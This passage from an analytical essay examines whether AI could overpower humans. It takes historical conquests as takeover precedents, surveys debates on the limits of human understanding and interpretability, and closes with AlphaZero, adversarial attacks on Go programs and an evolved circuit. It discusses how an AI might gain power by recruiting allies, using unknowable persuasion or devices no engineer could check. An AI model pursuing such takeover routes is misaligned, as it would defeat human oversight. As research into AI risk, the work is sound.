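The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru involved far greater differences in power, but they are a less controlled comparison because the Spaniards brought equipment their opponents lacked. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa while an army of some 40,000 was nearby, took a huge ransom for him and then killed him. Historians' explanations include the Spaniards' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within both empires, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

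Weapons alone can't explain the result, because ten cannon aren't enough to subdue a city. Cortés also had many local allies, who made up most of his army. Smallpox, to which many Spaniards were immune, swept through Tenochtitlan before the city fell. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the disease as much weight as military resources and strategy. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, arrived before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir in the 1520s, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war.

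The Spaniards also had experience of this kind of conquest. Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Montezuma in his own capital, and Pizarro did much the same to Atahualpa about thirteen years later. Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. He had an army at hand and no reason to expect an ambush from so small a party, so his judgement was sensible given the bad information he had.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, sees these events as evidence about AI, though he says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI by themselves. He argues that a small group with somewhat better technology and more cunning can conquer a region with thousands of times as many people, even if the group knows little about the place. He was responding to people who think a group would need more power than the rest of the world combined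 before it could take over. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured several of the main Indian Ocean ports for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Some readers of the post objected that disease was the main reason the Spaniards won. Kokotajlo answers that even if disease had made the American empires 90 per cent weaker, the Spaniards would still have been hopelessly outnumbered, so something else must have made up the difference. The objectors reply that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command breaks down, its fields go untended, and it may hardly function as a state. This is a good reply, but it assumes losses near 90 per cent, a figure that generally describes the decline over a century or so of repeated epidemics. The toll by the time of the conquests was probably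 a good deal smaller.

Albuquerque's campaign is better evidence for Kokotajlo on this point, because disease did not help Albuquerque. But he took ports rather than whole civilisations, and conquests of that size are common enough in history that luck and talent could explain one. Kokotajlo could also make the weaker claim that small groups can win when their opponents are in chaos. The objectors find this trivial, but he still finds it alarming because wars and civil wars happen so often.

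Neither side of the dispute about disease has to assume that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so the conquests are very weak evidence about the returns to intelligence. They are better evidence that a group can gain great power by knowing things its opponents don't and by recruiting other people to fight for it. An AI system might be able to do both without being superintelligent.

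### The case that culture did most of the work

Vinding's "zero-to-one" argument is that the first steps into language and cumulative technology can't be repeated. Vinding bases this on the role of knowledge in human success. In Vinding's account, language let people accumulate technology, and technology such as books and telescopes then improved their knowledge.

Vinding adds that the range of human ability is wider than people assume. On the Elo scale for rating chess players, a beginner scores about 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882. He cites estimates that perfect play would score about 3600, which would put the best human about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfection. Much of the difference between a beginner and a master comes from study, so that gap also suggests how much one kind of brain can gain from knowledge. But Elo points measure the chance of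 winning, and equal distances on the scale need not mean equal differences in skill. Chess also has a ceiling at perfect play, so we can learn little from it about fields where the ceiling may be much higher.

In Hanson's version, human power lies mainly in the large stock of knowledge and tools that a whole society has built up, which no single mind can surpass. A brilliant newcomer might improve one part of this stock, but would depend on everyone else for the rest. Similarly, in Henrich's model, ln *N* is zero when there is only one learner, so any skill that is at all hard to copy declines from one round to the next. If Hanson is right, a superintelligent machine should be a valuable member of the world economy for a long time before it could do without the rest of that economy.

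A step can be impossible to repeat without being the largest, which is a problem for Vinding's argument. The Tasmanians and the British who colonised their island both had language and tools that earlier generations had improved. Vinding's criterion puts them on the same side of the divide, yet the capability gap between them was vast. He also says that the growth of knowledge accelerated in recent centuries, long after it began. Going from one to a thousand may matter more than going from zero to one, and the first step doesn't show how much more growth is possible.

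### Machines that share a culture

Hanson's argument is strongest against a lone machine that has to discover everything for itself, but AI systems begin with much of what humans have written down. Wills could not have looked up how to prepare nardoo, but the method is now in print and an AI system could have read about it. Some skills, such as the feel of working a material by hand, are still hard to learn from text, and an AI would have to acquire them in other ways.

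AI systems can also share what they learn far more easily than people can. A human needs about twenty years to grow up and absorb a culture, and some of what each generation knows is lost when it dies. A developer can copy a trained AI system exactly and run as many copies as the hardware allows. The copies could divide up a problem, pool their results and work faster than people do, although the time needed for experiments and construction might still limit their speed. A large enough group could build up its own shared knowledge, perhaps with little human input, and would no longer be Hanson's single mind facing an economy.

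AI could still gain this way even though, as Pope points out, it has already benefited from preserved knowledge, because the gain would come from the speed and scale at which new knowledge accumulates. But having many copies wouldn't necessarily produce much new knowledge. In Henrich's model, improvement depends on β, the variety in what learners come up with. A perfect copy has an α and a β of zero, so skills would never decay, but copying would never improve them either, however many copies there were. A million identical systems that all try the same thing might learn hardly more than one. Developers could give the copies different tasks and information, and the systems could run experiments deliberately instead of waiting for lucky mistakes. How much this would help depends on the systems, and we can't infer it from the human cases.

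More basically, comparing humans with one another can show that knowledge matters a great deal, but it can't show that a change in the brain would matter little. Burke, the Yandruwandha, the Tasmanians and the Spaniards all had human brains, so differences between them could only come from something else. Similarly, if a gardener grows tomatoes in one greenhouse, all at the same temperature, watering may explain every difference between the plants, even though temperature also matters to tomatoes.

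Culture needed brains that could learn it. Chimpanzees can learn from each other, and the ape experiments showed that they can acquire skills they failed to invent, but teaching has never given one a grasp of physics. Henrich himself attributes humans' success to their capacity for social learning, which is a feature of human brains. Vinding likewise calls the human brain by far the most cultural. The importance of culture therefore shows that much of the benefit of cognition came through what people could learn from others, not that cognition was unimportant.

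If that is how cognition helps, a mind that was better at learning could gain more from a culture than humans do. If Henrich's model is right, his equation gives a rough idea of how much more. With β at 1, sustaining a skill with an α of 8 takes about 1,700 learners. If the learners copied well enough to bring α down to 6, about 230 would be enough. A modest improvement in each learner would have the same effect as a sevenfold increase in their number, so a small group of such minds could keep up techniques that would die out in a human population of the same size.

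## Whether some ideas lie beyond human understanding

People in the eleventh century would have seen at once why running cold river water over the floors might cool a house. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to write, uses his example of showing them a sketch of an air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a good solution, because they would not know the facts that make it work.

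An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it. The hot gas flows through a coil outside the house, where it loses heat to the air and turns into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a second coil, inside the house, where the pressure is much lower. There it evaporates and draws heat out of the room. An electric motor keeps the cycle going. Nobody in the eleventh century knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure, or that electricity could drive a motor, so nobody could have told a working air conditioner from a fake by looking at it.

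An agent is strongly uncontainable to an observer if it can win by strategies that the observer would not recognise as working even if shown them in advance. This is a stronger condition than being hard to predict. Nobody could have predicted every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, without being able to play at least as well as it did, but each move came from a list of legal moves that its opponents could also see. Surprising people doesn't even require superior intelligence. Arbital points out that a program can baffle humans by searching a part of a rich domain that they find awkward, even if it is worse than they are overall.

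Some domains leave more room than others for strategies beyond human understanding. Chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no intellect will ever turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and a mind that knew more about it might use methods of persuasion that would seem pointless to a person reading a description of them.

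The people who saw the sketch of the air conditioner lacked only knowledge, like the metalworker with his drawing of a radio, so the example does not show that any idea is unlearnable. A patient teacher could have taught them how it works, starting with a bicycle pump, whose barrel gets warm as it compresses the air inside. The example reaches only the second of the four grades. That would be enough to cause trouble, since a machine that knew a few more facts of physics than humans do could use devices whose plans no engineer could check. But lessons wouldn't help a chimpanzee shown the same sketch.

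### Arguments that human concepts have permanent limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine. They cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, and we can imagine a whole species like them. Its members would talk and know a good deal about the world, and a few might take up philosophy. One might suspect that the world contains things none of them could ever conceive. Another might object that this suspicion is meaningless because nobody can say what those things are. The first would be right, and Nagel argues that humans have no better reason than the second philosopher to suppose that reality stops where their concepts do.

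Nagel's argument shows that the fourth grade of the scale, ideas that are unlearnable in principle, makes sense for humans. "An idea no human could grasp" is therefore not a contradiction in terms, although some people think it is. The argument doesn't establish whether any such ideas exist, because nobody surpasses us in understanding as we surpass the nine-year-olds.

His better-known argument, as the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter recounts it, is that we can picture having leathery wings and sonar but cannot know what a bat's experience is like for the bat. This may be a real limit on human knowledge, but it has little to do with capability, since an engineer can build a sonar set without knowing what it feels like to sense with sonar.

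The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for the condition of a mind that, by its nature, cannot form the concepts needed to understand something. His main example is how the brain gives rise to consciousness. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes his reasoning, which he calls the CALM conjecture, short for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". McGinn thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. This works well in chemistry, where atoms combine into molecules by fairly regular rules, but he thinks conscious states do not arise from parts of the brain in this way. In his view, the true explanation could be natural and no more complicated than those of chemistry, yet humans could be unable to understand it because it does not follow this pattern.

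If McGinn is right, the explanation of consciousness falls in the fourth grade. His argument is more specific than Nagel's, because he names both the idea humans cannot reach and the feature of the mind that blocks them. It is also easier to doubt. Boudry and colleagues call his CALM conjecture speculative and say it bears little relation to current cognitive science.

Other arguments for closure start from the origin or the structure of the mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection is economical and would not have produced a brain able to grasp truths that made no difference to survival. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues, without relying on evolution, that any finite thinking system has an internal structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". His argument also applies to machines, so there would be thoughts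 a superintelligence could not think, and these might or might not include the ones beyond humans.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that some aspects of reality could be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The title of Rees (2014), *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, is the belief he wants scientists to give up. He thinks the human intellect "may hit the buffers", though most fields have a long way to go first. In a later essay, quoted in Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, he writes that a science could end either because researchers had finished the subject or because they had reached the limits of their brains. He suspects they would reach those limits first with very complex systems, such as the brain itself.

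Rees says only that there "could be" such limits, and a comparison with chimpanzees can't establish more than that. Humans may have something that chimpanzees lack and that is enough to understand anything, or they may be another species with limits, only slightly wider ones. Even if humans wonder what they are missing and chimpanzees never do, that doesn't show that humans can understand everything, because one of Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could wonder too and would still never understand Maxwell's equations.

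Wolpert (2022), an essay by the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert, takes the possibility furthest. He distinguishes what we cannot know from what we cannot conceive. Nobody will ever know what Julius Caesar dreamed on his tenth birthday, but anyone can understand the question. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, cannot conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether humans might likewise be unable to conceive of some things, and he gives two reasons to think so. Intelligence uses a lot of a body's resources, so evolution would be unlikely to supply much more of it than an animal needs. And every other species we know of has narrow limits, so it would be odd if ours had none.

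The obvious objection is that mathematics lets humans reason about infinite sets and thousand-dimensional spaces, which our ancestors never had to deal with. Wolpert answers that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. Mathematics fits the physical world well, but perhaps only because we fail to notice what doesn't fit. He accepts that nobody can settle the question from within human thought, and raises the idea of asking our AI successors.

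If human understanding is limited because it works with finite strings of symbols, a superintelligence running on a digital computer would share that limit, since the computer works with them too. A person could also print out whatever the machine had stored and read each symbol, but would have difficulty making sense of it.

### What tools and other people add

Boudry and colleagues think that arguments for closure confuse two conditions. In representational closure, a species can never form an accurate theory of some part of the world. In imaginative closure, it can have the theory but cannot get an intuitive grasp of it. They illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Each added dimension doubles the number of corners, from 4 in a square to 8 in a cube and 16 in a tesseract. Mathematicians can also work out a tesseract's edges, faces and symmetries,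 but probably none of them can picture one.

The first kind of closure matters much more to the question of power. Nobody can easily picture curved space-time, yet the satellite navigation in a phone relies on the theory that describes it. A machine would gain no practical advantage over humans merely by finding the same theory obvious.

The two sides disagree most directly about quantum mechanics. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan argues that most physicists understand the theory no better than chimpanzees do, and accept it because its predictions are extraordinarily accurate. Boudry and colleagues use the same example to argue the other side. If humans count as closed to the quantum world, then people can be closed to a subject and still develop a theory of it good enough to build lasers and semiconductors.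 If humans don't count as closed to it, then bewilderment is a poor sign of closure, even though it is a large part of McGinn's evidence about consciousness.

Physicists get better at understanding quantum mechanics with experience. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts can often feel that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Analogies help, and one analogy can build on another. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, and Isaac Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Physicists can also write quantum mechanics in different mathematical forms that give identical predictions but suggest different ways to picture it. Boudry and colleagues conclude that a limit to human understanding would probably resemble a swamp, in which each further step takes more effort,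 rather than a wall.

They also object that believers in closure usually consider a single unaided brain. Instruments turn ultraviolet light into something we can see, and computer models can calculate the future climate, which nobody can work out in their head. Probably no individual understands every detail of the experiments that found the Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, but physicists collectively do.

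Boudry and colleagues illustrate how wrong a forecast of human limits could have been by imagining alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans would never cope with curved space-time or wave functions, because their brains had evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then.

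The history of science is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a specific idea and says that humans will never understand it. It is much weaker evidence that no such idea exists, because it is a list of things people managed to understand, and that list would be the same whether or not other ideas were beyond everyone. Boudry and colleagues grant that some theories may never be fully understood. But they reject the confidence of people like McGinn, who would have to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, could bring us closer to explaining consciousness. To show that, McGinn would need to know more about consciousness than he thinks a human can.

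If the swamp is the right picture, the hard cases belong in the third grade, ideas that humans can't learn in practice. But relying on teams and tools also changes what it means for humans to understand something. A thousand physicists can reasonably claim to understand an experiment together, but it would be strange to credit humanity with the understanding if a machine did nearly all the reasoning and one person pressed the button.

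### Deutsch's argument from universal computation

Deutsch claims more than Boudry and colleagues do. His argument that humans are universal explainers is easier to assess with its steps set apart.

1. Thinking is a physical process, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical process.
2. All universal computers can run the same programs. They differ only in speed and memory.
3. A human being is a universal computer.
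4. Where humans lack speed or memory, technology can supply it.
5. So humans can understand anything that any other mind can understand.

Most computer scientists would accept the first step, though it is an unproven assumption about physics. One well-known dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, thinks human understanding goes beyond computation. The second step rests on Alan Turing's 1936 description of a single machine that could imitate any other, given the other machine's rules as part of its input.

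Turing's machine, however, needs unlimited memory, which no physical system, including a brain, has. Deutsch answers that people can make more memory whenever they need it, and he quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. With enough paper, the third and fourth steps are at least roughly true, since a literate adult can follow any list of simple instructions.

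The last step of the argument is doubtful because it assumes that anyone who can carry out a computation can also understand what it is about. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks no Chinese but has a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. By following the rules, he sends out replies that a native speaker would find sensible, without knowing what any of them mean. Many philosophers respond that the man together with his rulebook understands Chinese. Even if they are right, that doesn't help Deutsch, whose argument requires the man himself to understand. Yudkowsky's immortal with an endless paper tape could likewise carry out a computation without understanding what it is about.

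The step from carrying out any computation to understanding any idea would also imply that a chimpanzee might be able to understand quantum theory. Mathematicians have described universal machines with fewer than thirty rules, each specifying what the machine writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Ayumu, the chimpanzee in the memory tests, learned the order of nine numerals, so a trainer could conceivably teach a chimpanzee thirty simple rules. With enough tape and time, the animal could then carry out any computation, including a simulation of a physicist thinking about quantum theory. It would not understand quantum theory as a result, and a human who simulated a superintelligence in the same way might not understand its ideas either.

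Deutsch holds that humans are universal computers that also run a special kind of program, one that can create explanations. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer too, but it explains nothing because it has no such program. He thinks our species gained this ability in a single jump, which he compares to one in systems for writing numbers. Some ancient notations ran out of symbols at a certain size, and a small change of rule gave a notation that could express any whole number. If explanation works the same way, a mind either has the ability or lacks it, and a superintelligence could not have a better version of it.

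This is a more plausible theory, but Turing's result no longer supports it. Deutsch says he only tentatively assumes that explanation and related abilities come together. The comparison with numbers can also be used against him. A notation that can express every whole number may still be unable to express one half, so it is universal only for whole numbers. Human thought might likewise be able to reach every explanation of one kind and none of another.

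People's abilities don't look like the result of a single jump either. Some people learn general relativity in a year and others never manage it, even with good teaching. Differences in interest, confidence and willingness to spend time surely explain a lot of this, but Deutsch's defenders would need them to explain all of it. They would also have to explain the limits of people with severe intellectual disabilities in the same way, or else treat these people as lacking the ability altogether.

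A computer's owner can wipe it and install any program that fits, but a human learner has to build each new idea out of ideas they already have. If evolution left people with a fixed habit of thought that keeps them from representing a certain kind of idea, having more paper to write on won't remove it. People might work around such a habit once they noticed it, but they might never notice it.

Deutsch's second argument, which doesn't involve computers, is that claiming some part of the world makes sense only to superhuman minds amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, and is no better than believing in gods. Horgan replies that the opposite view is less scientific, because humans evolved through natural selection to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Deutsch's comparison with gods seems unfair to Rees, since chimpanzees' inability to understand quantum theory doesn't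 lead anyone to think electrons are supernatural.

A smaller but useful result still holds. If an explanation consists of finitely many steps, each simple enough for a person to check, then a person with enough time and paper could follow it to the end. This leaves the fourth grade undecided, because a person can follow every step without understanding the explanation. It also leaves the third grade entirely open, because the time and paper required might be far more than anyone has.

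### How much one person can read

Somebody who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, gets through roughly 36 million words a year. Over fifty years, that comes to 1.8 billion words, or about 18,000 books of 100,000 words each. This is a generous limit, since few people could read hard material at that speed, and nobody would remember much of the earliest books by the end.

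A longer explanation that nobody can shorten or divide is therefore unlearnable in practice. Machines already contain longer strings of numbers. A neural network with 100 billion weights (the numbers that determine what it does) would take about 56 such lifetimes to read once, counting each weight as one word.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that explanations of what advanced AI does will often either leave things out or be impossible for people to follow. For example, a network might decide on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. It could report the two most important facts, but the other 98 also counted, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different. Or it could report all hundred facts and their weights, which would be accurate but useless to the applicant. A superintelligence's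 explanations would have the same problem.

One reply is that people can compress an explanation. A table of a planet's position at every minute for a thousand years would fill a library, but Newton's laws and a few starting measurements give almost the same information on a page. Yampolskiy answers with a counting argument which shows that no method can compress everything. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings that are at least ten digits shorter. Each short string can stand for only one long one, so any method can save ten or more digits on fewer than 1 per cent of the long strings.

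The counting argument is sound, but it concerns strings in general, and most of those are random noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a neural network can handle new cases only because it has learned regularities in its training data. Regularities make compression possible, so a machine's successful ideas should compress much better than random strings, though nobody knows whether they would always become small enough for a human mind to hold. A shorter text is also not necessarily clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original document but no easier to understand.

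Yampolskiy also counts an explanation as successful only if it is 100 per cent accurate. By that standard, nobody understands a car engine, because nobody can list the positions of its atoms, but a mechanic understands it well enough to repair it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how much detail people need depends on what they want to do. A rough account that would be enough to use a machine's invention might not be enough to be sure it is safe.

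His other arguments for the fourth grade are weaker. He says that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully understand a mind with many more. That is true if full understanding means holding a complete copy of the other mind, but by that standard nobody fully understands an engine either. He also suggests that ideas requiring an IQ above 250 must be out of reach, since nobody has scored so high. But IQ scores compare people with one another and don't measure the difficulty of ideas, so it isn't clear what it would mean for an idea to require such a score.

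Division of labour greatly extends the limit. Suppose a thousand people each spend a lifetime reading a different 1.8 billion words, and each writes a summary a thousandth as long. Together the summaries come to 1.8 billion words, which one more person could read in a lifetime. Two generations could work through an explanation of 1.8 trillion words this way, and another layer of readers would multiply that total by a thousand.

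Dividing an idea among many people works only if each part makes sense without most of the others. Suppose a publisher gave each page of a detective novel to a different reader and asked for a one-line summary. Every reader could summarize their page well, and the summaries could still fail to identify the murderer, because the clue on page 12 looks like a remark about the weather until page 290. Specialists checking different parts of a long mathematical proof can face the same difficulty. Machines could help by tracking the connections between parts, but the person overseeing the work would then be trusting the machines rather than understanding the whole.

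The remaining reply is that people could augment their own brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), an essay about what physics may never discover, treats the brain's speed and capacity as limits that such improvements could lift, though it says nobody knows whether the improvement could continue indefinitely. Someone who remembered more and read faster might well learn what an ordinary person could not.

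But augmentation changes only the people who receive it, so an idea would be just as hard for everyone else to understand. An augmented physicist might be no more able to explain her discovery to unaugmented colleagues than an adult is to explain mortgage interest to a two-year-old.

The essay also argues that solving a problem in time may be necessary to preserve the conditions in which people can solve problems at all. A society that needs an answer within ten years but would take two hundred to understand it may never get the chance. The third grade can therefore matter as much in practice as the fourth, especially if a machine can use an idea as soon as it finds it.

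### Whether AI systems have alien concepts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network produces its answers. They can succeed only if humans can understand the network's methods, an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi state explicitly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture the concepts a machine uses and the concepts humans have as two overlapping sets. Humans lack some of the machine's concepts but could learn them if somebody found a good explanation. In tests, for example, grandmasters have learned some concepts from a chess program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that humans could not grasp even with good explanations. They conjecture that generally intelligent systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to what the systems do.

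Ayonrinde and Jaburi state Explanatory Optimism in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as its explanatory knowledge falls within some class of complexity. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this with Deutsch's view and hope that somebody will prove a version of it, much as Turing proved that one machine could imitate any other. They have not yet defined the class, so it is unclear which minds the strong form covers.

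They acknowledge that they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They argue that their field needs the weak form, but it could still be false. Studying current systems could provide some evidence, but language models learned mostly from human writing, so they have probably picked up many human concepts. A later machine that learned mainly from its own experiments might have far fewer.

Even if the strong form is true, some ideas could still fall into the third grade, because the strong form assumes that people have enough time, concise explanations and memory aids, which they might lack. The weak form leaves open that a small part of a machine's thinking is permanently out of reach, and that part could be the one that matters. For example, someone who understood an air conditioner's casing, fan, motor and wiring would understand most of it, but they couldn't say why the room got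 cold without knowing what the gas was for.

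## Chess ideas and devices that machines found first

Board games offer unusually good evidence about ideas that machines found before people did. Players have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can check whether an idea is new. They can also use a strong program to estimate how good it is.

The most famous example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked so strange that many players thought somebody had put the stone in the wrong place. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. AlphaGo won the game. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion whose commentary appears in *Learning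 to Play* (2026), thought no human would have dared to play the move because its value was too hard to estimate, which is very different from finding it unintelligible.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the numbers inside its neural network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that the program had and humans lacked.

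When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, more than 16,000 of them in the layers that mattered most here. The program also searches ahead, which leaves a record of the line of play it preferred and of lines it rated lower. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights, *v*, that told the two apart. If *z*⁺ is the list of numbers at some step of the preferred line and *z*⁻ the list at the same step of a worse one, the weighted sum should be higher for the preferred line:

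*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

Suppose a layer held the numbers 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred line and 5, 4 and 3 in the worse one. A weight of 1 on the third number and 0 on the others separates the lines, 7 against 3. Other weights would also work, so the method compares many steps and several worse lines, and favours solutions in which most weights are zero. The resulting weights, *v*, are a candidate concept. They come with a collection of positions in which they pick out AlphaZero's plan, but no name or description.

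Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so they went through two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier saved version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version trained on some of those positions and was then tested on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from grandmasters' games could reproduce the concept's weights. If the human patterns did as well, the concept was probably not new. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

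Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The first player went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, the second from 4 to 7 and the third from 3 to 5, also out of 12. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward.

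One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but not how to combine the two like this. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

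Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and it is too small to support a much stronger claim. Scores, which measured how often players gave AlphaZero's answer, rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The fourth player's gain of a single puzzle could easily be luck. The second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first, and no comparison group attempted it without a lesson. The players may also have learned only to expect odd answers and so looked harder for odd moves, though players at that level do this anyway.

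The study first discarded any concept that a weaker network could not learn from a modest number of examples, so the grandmasters saw only good candidates for learning. Their success is evidence that humans had overlooked some learnable ideas in a game they had studied for centuries, but it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn. The five concepts without improvement may still have been within reach, since the players had little time and only four examples of each.

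### Human Go since 2016

Go offers a much larger sample. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. A move's grade is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it loses compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 60 per cent of the time and the player's move 57 per cent, the grade is 97. Grades hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

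*Computers and chess masters*, which reviews this research, puts the gain at about two percentage points in less than two years, after which it levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Even a two-point gain can add up because a game contains many moves.

Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game on record. Before the programs arrived, these moves were slightly worse than other moves, scoring about 0.61 points lower after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

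Memorising the machines' moves surely helped the professionals in the opening, but it can't account for all of their improvement. About 40 per cent of human moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved as well. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences. Players also got better at replying when an opponent departed from the machine's line.

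Timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to a general trend in Go.

People have nonetheless closed only a small part of the gap. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900 in Go, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Taken at face value, a gap of 1,285 points means that the human would score about one point in every 1,600 games. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from ideas. A program that examines thousands of future positions before each move may owe its strength to that search rather than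 to ideas people could learn. Where there are ideas to learn, language may help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising solutions found by AI, notes that models can now explain their moves in English, although a fluent explanation isn't necessarily the real reason for a move.

### A trick that beats superhuman programs

Programs with those ratings can still be beaten. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It did not play Go well, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In its most effective attack, it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save a huge number of stones.

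The same trick worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and beat the machines without a computer's help. A lot of work on defences followed. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three: training a program on hand-made examples of the trap, training it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with versions of the ring. So as of mid-2024 the weakness remained, even though the game has fixed rules and the programs are far stronger than any person.

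This result counts against the expectation that a large cognitive gap means victory in every encounter. An opponent who can steer play into situations the stronger side has never met may win despite being much weaker overall. But a machine found the attack by playing KataGo over and over, and people then understood it, much as the grandmasters understood the bishop's detour.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

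Devices that machines design raise a harder problem than games do, because the physical world contains more than the designer puts into the rules. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the classic case. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a chip whose wiring a computer can change by loading a new configuration. He evolved a circuit within a 10 by 10 square of logic cells, each able to perform a simple operation and connect to its neighbours.

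The task was to tell two tones apart, one at 1 kilohertz and one at 10 kilohertz. An engineer would normally use a clock to time each wave. Thompson's circuit had no clock and, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes, no external components. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, while a logic cell responds within a few billionths of a second, so a hundred cells had to measure intervals vastly longer than their response time. swisswuff.ch's *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a reposted magazine article, says the task appeared impossible for a human designer.

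The computer started from random configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played the chip both tones and scored how differently it responded. It then made the next generation from the better configurations, with some random changes. After thousands of generations, the circuit gave one steady output for the low tone and another for the high one.

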